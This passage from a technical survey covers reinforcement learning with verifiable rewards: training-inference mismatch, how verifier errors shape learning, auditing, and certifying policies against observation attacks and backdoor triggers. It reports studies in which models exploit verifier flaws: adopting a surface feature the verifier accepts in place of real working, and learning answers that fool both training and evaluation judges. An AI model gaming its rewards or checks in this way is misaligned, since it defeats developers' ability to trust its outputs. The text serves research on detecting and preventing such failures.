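### Disagreements about the remedy

VeXact also provides a standard for judging corrections. Truncating the ratios of single tokens and rejecting answers with too much accumulated mismatch together produced a reward curve close to VeXact's. Zhang and colleagues had less success with importance sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. Most of the corrections they tried delayed the collapse but made it worse than in training without any correction, and only token-level truncation prevented it.

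They concluded that the mismatch is partly an optimisation problem. It grew with gradient noise and stayed small when they lowered the learning rate to a tenth. Since a low rate wastes time early in training, they kept the normal rate until the average answer length surged, then halved the rate at intervals until it reached a tenth of its starting value. This stabilised training for both models they tested and raised the models' best validation scores.

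The two explanations are compatible. The VeXact run stayed stable at the learning rate where the vLLM run collapsed, so the numerical differences were necessary for that collapse. The learning-rate experiments show that the size of these differences depends on the weights that training reaches.

Yu and colleagues compared remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, which they trained on grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

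| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token truncation, fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Token masking | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Sequence truncation | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| FP16 arithmetic | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

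The paper's method has the highest average for each model, but leads masking by less than a point. Training without correction improved all three models, so these runs did not reproduce the collapses seen elsewhere. However, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on Qwen1.5-MoE reduced the average from 31.4 to 8.9, far below the untrained model's.

The evidence on FP16 also conflicts. FP16 and the more common BF16 both store a number in 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites two studies in which switching to FP16 made training more stable. Yu and colleagues found little benefit, and Gu and colleagues could not train with FP16 weights because gradients became too small for the format to represent.

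### Sampling at low precision

Many developers accept a larger mismatch to speed up generation, storing the sampler's weights in 8 or even 4 bits while keeping the training engine at 16 bits. When Gu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average mathematics score was 45.7, compared with 52.1 for 16-bit sampling. Using the same low-precision arithmetic in the training engine's forward calculations raised the score to 51.2, and training was still 1.3 times as fast as with 16-bit sampling. This method also discards answers whose ratios are too extreme.

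Such ratios often come from repetitive or garbled text that the low-precision sampler produces in long answers. Its tokens have low probabilities, so a small change in probability produces a large ratio. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 2.5, while the same increase from 0.77 to 0.80 gives 1.04.

Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, found that a simpler correction, truncating token ratios at 2, was enough when they sampled answers of up to 20,000 tokens with 8-bit numbers. Accuracy stayed close to that of 16-bit sampling throughout training for both an 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Without truncation, the smaller model's accuracy dropped noticeably. Their result may be better because they did not go down to 4 bits, which the other system also supports, and because they used each batch for only one update, which removes another source of mismatch.

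Exact agreement is possible, as VeXact shows, but Gu and colleagues put the usual cost of bit-for-bit matching at about half the speed.

### How random scoring errors shrink the signal

Even with identical engines, the model learns from whatever the verifier rewards. Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and β the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose for now that errors are random and depend only on whether the answer is correct.

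A correct answer then scores 1 − β on average and a wrong one scores α. The gap between them is

J = 1 − α − β.

If a fraction c of the answers to a prompt are correct, the average score is α + Jc. Subtracting it leaves

- J(1 − c) for a correct answer, and
- −Jc for a wrong one.

If a fraction c of the answers are correct, a perfect verifier gives correct answers an advantage of 1 − c and incorrect ones −c. Random errors multiply both values by J = 1 − α − β, where α is the rate at which the verifier accepts incorrect answers and β is the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.3, J is 0.6. If half the answers are correct, the average score is 0.4, and the expected advantages are +0.3 and −0.3 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.61 instead of ±1.

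Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this implies for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share w of wrong answers changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in the scores only slow this down. At J = 0, correct and wrong answers score equally, so nothing pushes the model in either direction. If J is negative, wrong answers score higher and take over. A KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point changes the prediction. Training then settles where the two forces balance, so a lower J also reduces the final accuracy.

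To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. They randomly flipped the results of the code tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
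| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually match the clean one.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, possibly because the formula divides by σ. When 12.8% of answers are correct, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the formula gives more than twice the speed with only false negatives. Late in training, the same theory predicts better results with only false positives, because the error then falls as 1/t² instead of 1/t, but these runs ended long before that stage.

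### Three results that seem to conflict

Published experiments on faulty scores have led to opposite conclusions:

| Fault | Test | Correct training signal | Faulty training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Wrong reference answer for every question | MATH-500 | | 9 points lower |
| Verifier accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature | Arithmetic | 85.6% | 0.6% |

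*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reviews a result from Lv and colleagues. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at 4.8% and learned almost as much with rewards reversed on some questions as it did without the reversals. The model could not identify which questions had reversed rewards, and correct answers still earned more on average (J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2).

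*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that label quality matters. An earlier study had reported large gains from training on answers that were all supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang found that many of these answers were right, either because a question had several valid answers or because the software failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 wrong labels. Its MATH-500 score was 9 points lower than with correct labels, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

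They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. In a sample of 600 questions from a dataset for translating English into database queries, 372 of the reference queries were wrong. Five models trained on the original queries were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered scores by 3.8 points, and making half the labels wrong lowered them by a little over 3. J predicts less damage from wrong labels, because a wrong label gives credit only to the answers that match it, while reversing a question's rewards gives credit to every wrong answer. The similar losses therefore suggest that wrong labels do more harm than their number implies, although the two studies used different models. One possible reason is that an earlier version of the model had produced these labels, so they rewarded mistakes that it already tended to make.

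The third result is far outside this range. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimal numbers and added specific faults to a correct verifier. In one case, the verifier also accepted any answer with a particular surface feature, even if the sum was wrong. The model learned to produce the feature and stopped solving the problems.

### How a rare error takes over

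An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and 1% of its wrong answers have a feature that the verifier always accepts. The false-positive rate is only 0.01, so J is 0.99. But an answer with the feature always scores 1, while the average score is about 0.21, so it gets the same advantage as a correct answer. If the feature is easier to learn than arithmetic, it becomes more common during training. Once every answer has it, the false-positive rate is 1 and J is 0. The corruption bounds for fixed datasets assume a limit on the number of false records, but here the model's learning increases that number.

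The outcome depends on which habits come with the feature. Egashira and colleagues found that models did not simply insert the feature into their usual answers. With one feature, the models kept their normal working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With the feature that led to 0.6% accuracy, they adopted a style of answer that replaced the working with invented results.

In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer and learning stalled, but accuracy did not collapse because aiming for a close answer still requires most of the arithmetic. Accuracy did collapse when the verifier accepted an asymmetric range around the correct answer, although its error rate was lower than with the symmetric range.

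Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual. Random errors also mostly delayed learning.

### Does the structure of the errors explain the conflict?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and errors tied to particular questions reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The three results above fit this account.

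Naturally occurring faults also fit this pattern. Incomplete tests for one set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, because the model did not learn to exploit the gaps. When a language model served as the judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed after the model being trained found worthless answers that the judge accepted.

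But structure does not explain everything. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. Even random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

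One suspected reason is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Gains on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a training method tolerates errors. This weakness is widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

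The classification is also easier to apply after training than before it. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and the surest evidence that a model can do this is that it already has. Egashira and colleagues found a way to partly predict the damage. In their tests, the loss of accuracy tracked how often the feature appeared at the start, multiplied by the advantage it brought. However, developers can calculate this product only for features they already suspect.

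Error rates measured before training are still useful for comparing checkers' random errors. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J (1 minus the two error rates) is about 0.90. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. These rates can change as the answers do. One verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

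### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows both error rates, replacing each score r with (r − α)/J removes the bias. With α at 0.1 and J at 0.6, an accepted answer scores 1.5 and a rejected one −0.17. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0. The correction also magnifies the noise, especially when J is small. In GRPO, it must come after the division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel it.

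A related method needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. When the first verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. Zhu and Kang tried the same method on wrong labels and supplied the true error rates, but it did no better than ordinary GRPO. No one has tested either method on an error that the model can learn to trigger.

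### What the training record cannot show

In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, use the training record alone to tell which accepted answers are wrong. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, answer and score, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. They assume that the verifier accepts all correct answers but may also accept wrong ones.

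The argument resembles the one about hidden confounders, where different worlds fit the same log. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and half are wrong in the second. Training uses only the scores, which are the same in both worlds, so the record is the same too. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time in the second world therefore goes off just as often in the first, where nothing is wrong.

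Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we cannot tell from the record which ones. For any accepted answer, a monitor would mislabel it at least half the time in some world consistent with the record. No adjustment to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because any group of accepted answers it makes less likely is the correct group in some world consistent with the record. Penalties that keep the model near its starting point have the same limitation.

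The proofs do not rule out useful monitors in practice, because a person who reads the answers, or a program that flags empty ones, uses information about correctness that the verifier's scores do not contain.

### What partial auditing restores

An audit supplies this knowledge by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each update:

1. Find the change in the weights that most quickly lowers the probability of the errors found by auditing.
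2. Remove any part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate.
3. Add the rest, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the ordinary update.

The adjustment doesn't change the total probability of accepted answers, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to accepted answers that are correct. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, correct labels, audits that cover all the accepted errors the model produces, and an adjustment strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's rewards. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, total accuracy can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

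The method worked with less auditing in a small experiment. Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only part of each answer. The prompts hinted at wrong answers that would pass this check. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

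This task had one common type of error, so even a few audits would reveal it. Rare errors take longer to find. If each step yields 256 accepted answers and one in 1,000 contains a particular error, auditing a quarter of the answers finds that error about once every 16 steps. The error is easier to find as it becomes more common, but by then the model has already begun to learn it.

Egashira and colleagues tried switching periodically to a correct verifier instead. When they used it on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered the error. Which answers are checked can matter more than how many. In a study of models that learn from their own majority votes, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers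 chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

The judge used to check a trained model can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge the researchers used to measure real quality.

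## Testing the finished policy instead of trusting its data

Once training ends, a policy is a fixed function from observations to actions, so a tester can run it without knowing how it was trained. Bounds from these tests are equally valid whether the training data was clean, poisoned or confounded. However, someone has to run the policy in its environment, or in an accurate model of that environment, before relying on it.

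### Fresh trials

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is above about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

With 1,000 runs and no failures, the limit is 0.3%. One failure raises it to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

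The bound needs no assumption about the training data, but it makes several about the trials:

- The trials are representative. A thousand runs on dry roads reveal little about icy ones.
- The environment stays the same. If the probabilities of whole episodes shift by a total variation distance of 0.01, a failure rate of 0.3% can rise to 1.3%.
- The tester did not use the same trials to select the policy. Suppose 100 policies each fail 0.5% of the time. If each gets 1,000 runs, there is a 49% chance that at least one shows no failures, and the 0.3% limit would be wrong for that policy. The tester can run the chosen policy another 1,000 times, or use a limit of 7.6/n, which holds for all 100 policies at once.
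- The tester recognises every failure. If the check misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

### Adding noise to limit an attacker

Ordinary trials do not show how a policy would behave if someone tampered with its sensors. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extends such trials to this case. The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state, and can choose each change after seeing everything that has happened so far. The only limit is that the total size of the changes over the episode, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, must not exceed a budget B.

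The method has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation, both in the trials and after deployment. Training with the same noise helps the policy cope with it.
2. Run many episodes without an attacker, and count how often the return reaches a chosen threshold.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the probability of reaching the threshold.
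4. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, 1,000 noisy runs without a failure give a p of 0.997. The success rate is then at least 96% under any attack with B equal to σ, 77% with B at 2σ, and 40% with B at 3σ. With more noise, the certificate weakens more slowly as the attack grows, but the task also becomes harder, so p may fall.

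The tester bounds the average return by repeating the calculation for several thresholds. Suppose the return is 0, 50 or 100, and the confidence limits are 0.99 for reaching 50 and 0.90 for reaching 100. With B equal to σ, these limits fall to 0.91 and 0.61, so the average return under attack is at least 50 × 0.91 + 50 × 0.61 = 76.

The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the task. Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game in which the policy succeeds if the first number in its noisy observation is below a cut-off. An attacker who raises that number by B reduces the success rate to exactly the bound.

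### Why episodes need their own proof

Researchers had already used this formula for image classifiers, where the attacker changes a single input before the noise is added. This change moves the centre of the noisy input's bell-shaped distribution by at most B and leaves its shape the same.

During an episode, the agent's actions can reveal the noise. Suppose a robot turns left whenever its first noisy reading is low. An attacker who sees the turn learns something about the noise and can change the second reading by an amount that depends on that noise. The two readings together then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the proof for classifiers does not apply.

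Kumar and colleagues first show that for any attacker who acts at random, some attacker who follows a fixed rule does at least as much damage. They then merge the disturbances one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode. Because the noise is the same in every direction, only the size of a disturbance affects the worst case. The bound for every adaptive attacker is therefore the same as for one who uses the whole budget on the first number of the first observation.

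Attacking the first observation may not work best against a particular policy. In Pong, for example, an attacker would do better to wait until the ball is near the paddle.

### Certified returns since 2021

The original experiments used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified return of the noisy policies was higher than the return ordinary policies achieved under a practical attack. The certificates did not extend well to full games of Pong.

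Long episodes are harder to certify because the budget covers the whole episode. If an attacker changes every observation by 0.1σ, the total is σ after 100 steps and 3σ after 900. In the earlier example, going from 100 to 900 steps lowers the guaranteed success rate from 96% to 40%.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) changes the training to get stronger certificates. It widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, so that a disturbance is less likely to change which action is chosen. Widening the gap in an ordinary value network led to overestimated values, so the method trains one network in the usual way and a second that imitates the first one's actions while widening the gap.

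This doubled the certified return for some budgets on a version of CartPole. It also helped in a driving simulator, but the gains on Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long on most tasks.

The certified disturbances for images are still tiny. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so turning one black pixel white in one frame would use a budget of 255. In Pong, the gains were clearest for total budgets between about 11 and 64.

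An average can also hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify

(1/β) × log( average of exp(β × return) ),

where β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times its variance. If a policy earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.9, but with β at −2 this measure is 0.75.

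In tests on CartPole, Lunar Lander and a machine-replacement problem, risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than ordinary training, especially for large disturbances, but too much risk aversion lowered them. The derivation of the certificates assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. The proof by Kumar and colleagues appears to remove this restriction, since it covers any set of episodes.

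### Certificates from networks and models

Other certificates come from analysing the policy's network, sometimes together with a model of the environment. The main examples are in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) and *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

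| Work | What it certifies | Disturbance | Model needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Average return | Any attack within a total budget | None, but many trial episodes | CartPole, Mountain Car, one-point Pong, 250 steps of Freeway |
| Everett and colleagues | The network's value for each action | Any bounded error in the current observation | None beyond the value network | CartPole, Pong, avoiding simulated pedestrians |
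| Yang and colleagues | Average return over a short horizon | Any bounded error at every step | A learned model with a known error | Four simulated robots |
| Zhi and colleagues | Average return and the chance of extreme returns | Random noise with a known distribution | The exact dynamics | Four problems with two to four state variables |

Everett and colleagues change how a trained network chooses actions so that it picks the one with the highest worst-case value. Suppose a robot's sensor may misplace a pedestrian by up to half a metre. Across the positions consistent with the reading, the network's value for going straight ranges from −20 to 10, and its value for swerving ranges from 4 to 6. The robot swerves, because 4 is higher than −20.

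Finding the exact limits is NP-complete, so the method computes wider ones by enclosing the output of each network unit between two straight lines. These limits are guaranteed to hold for the network's estimates, but not for the actual return. If training on a sparse log has made the network overestimate the value of swerving, the lower limit may be too high as well.

CAROL, a method by Yang and colleagues, tracks ranges of states through the policy and a learned model. In one of their examples, the state is 1, the observation may be off by up to 0.5, and the policy's action equals the number it observes. The reward and the next state both equal the state plus the action. The first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The total reward over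 the two steps is at least 4, compared with 6 without disturbances.

With neural networks, these ranges widen quickly. CAROL no longer gave good certificates for the four-legged Ant at 10 steps or for the half-cheetah at 20. The certified error was only 1/255, while training had allowed errors 13 to 19 times larger.

The learned model is another weak point because it may be inaccurate in states that were rare in training. To account for this, the theorem subtracts (1 − (1 − δ)^T) × C from the calculated return, where δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds the allowed amount, T is the number of steps and C is a constant. With δ at 0.1, as in the experiments, the subtraction is 65% of C after ten steps, but the reported values do not include it.

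CAROL still made the policies more robust in practice. An attack reduced the Ant's return from 4,052 to 406 with the algorithm CAROL builds on, but only from 5,697 to 5,362 with CAROL.

Zhi and colleagues use a function h that assigns a number to every state. If h(s) is never more than the immediate reward plus the average of h at the next state, and h is zero where episodes end, then h at the start is a lower bound on the average return. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and noise makes it fall with probability 0.1 at each step, which ends the episode. Setting h to 10 while the robot stands and 0 after it falls satisfies the condition, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the average return is at least 10. A value of 12 while it stands would violate the condition, because 1 + 0.9 × 12 is 11.8.

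The method trains a neural network to represent h and checks the condition on a fine grid of states, with a margin for the states in between. Any state that violates the condition goes back into training. The bounds closely enclosed the simulated returns, but the grid limits the method to small systems. With 50 points per variable, a grid has about 6 million points for four variables and 40 trillion for eight.

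### When nobody can run the policy

A hospital cannot try an unproven treatment policy on 1,000 patients just to measure its failure rate. Off-policy evaluation instead uses an existing log to estimate the new policy's expected reward. But this brings back most of the assumptions that fresh trials avoid.

One approach is importance sampling, the reweighting by action probabilities introduced earlier. To evaluate "always B" on the two-action log, it gives each of the ten records of B a weight of 100 and every record of A a weight of zero. The estimate is 10 × 100 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.9, with a margin of error of 0.43, compared with 0.043 for a thousand fresh trials of B.

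The estimate also depends on the collector's probabilities. If the log wrongly recorded B's probability as 2% instead of 1%, the weights would be 50 and the estimate would be 0.45, making B look worse than A.

The other main approach, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a value network for the new policy with repeated Bellman updates on the logged data and averages its values at the start of each episode. It needs no action probabilities, but it brings back the problems of extrapolation and Bellman completeness. In the repeated version of the two-action problem, it estimates a value of 90 for "always B", with a margin of 43.

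Neither approach removes hidden confounding. In the earlier hospital example, both would favour the tablet, although the infusion is the better treatment.

Using the same log for training and evaluation is also a problem because the lucky records that made B look good in training make it look good in evaluation too. Splitting the log avoids this but leaves only five records of B for evaluation, which gives a margin of 0.61. Splitting does not help with confounding or missing actions.

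### Choosing hyperparameters from the log

Most offline methods have hyperparameters that the log does not determine, such as the strength of a penalty or the size of an uncertainty set. In ordinary prediction, a user would choose hyperparameters by comparing errors on held-out data. In offline reinforcement learning, the error on a held-out log measures how well a value network fits its targets, but not how much reward the resulting policy would receive, so choosing hyperparameters offline is a form of off-policy evaluation.

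A simple option is to choose the policy whose own value network, or critic, gives the highest average value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this for policies that set how long buses wait at stops. It reports that four of the policies kept more regular gaps between buses than a policy trained online.

But high values can also indicate overestimation. In the repeated two-action problem, the learner without a penalty has a far higher estimate than the pessimistic learner, but its policy earns less if B's true mean is 0.5.

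A separate evaluator avoids relying on the policy's own critic, but it also has hyperparameters. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that fitted Q-evaluation usually needs online trials to tune its hyperparameters. The paper's method, TOReL, uses only logged data and found settings with high returns for the algorithms and datasets tested. An online tuning algorithm needed many trial episodes to find good settings reliably.

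*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) address how to choose the evaluator. Choosing the value function with the smallest squared mismatch is unreliable, as the earlier example with values 50, 0 and 100 showed.

The evidence for offline selection is therefore encouraging but limited. Researchers can check a chosen policy on a simulated benchmark by running it, but a hospital may not be able to. Published scores can also reflect undisclosed online tuning. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov that showed how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of online evaluations used for tuning.

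If the user can run some real trials, they can reserve them for a shortlist of policies. With 20 policies, returns between 0 and 100, and 50 runs per policy, all 20 average returns are within 26 points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs per policy, the margin is 5.8 points.

### Disturbed sensors and bad training data

Robustness to disturbances at run time does not imply robustness to bad training data. Suppose false records taught a robot to brake in every situation. No sensor attack can change its behaviour, so it is perfectly robust at run time, but its return is poor. Fresh trials would reveal the poor return, even to a tester who knew nothing about the false records.

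A voting certificate against poisoned data does not also cover a small error in the camera image, because that error could change many of the votes at once.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, train policies to withstand disturbed observations, though without a certificate. In their example, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wider bridge may be the better choice in fog, so the agent has to plan for sensor errors as well as react smoothly to them. Earlier methods trained an attacker alongside the agent, which doubled the number of interactions with the environment. The new method avoids the extra interactions by calculating the attacker's values from the agent's own, but it doesn't protect an agent that learns from false rewards.

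Backdoor attacks combine poisoned training data with a hidden trigger at run time. Ordinary trials will miss the backdoor if the trigger never appears in them. Policy smoothing's guarantee holds for any trigger within the budget B, however the policy learned to respond to it. But if pixel values range from 0 to 1, a white sticker covering 5 by 5 black pixels is a disturbance of size 5 in a single frame. With σ at 0.1, that is 50 times σ, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero.
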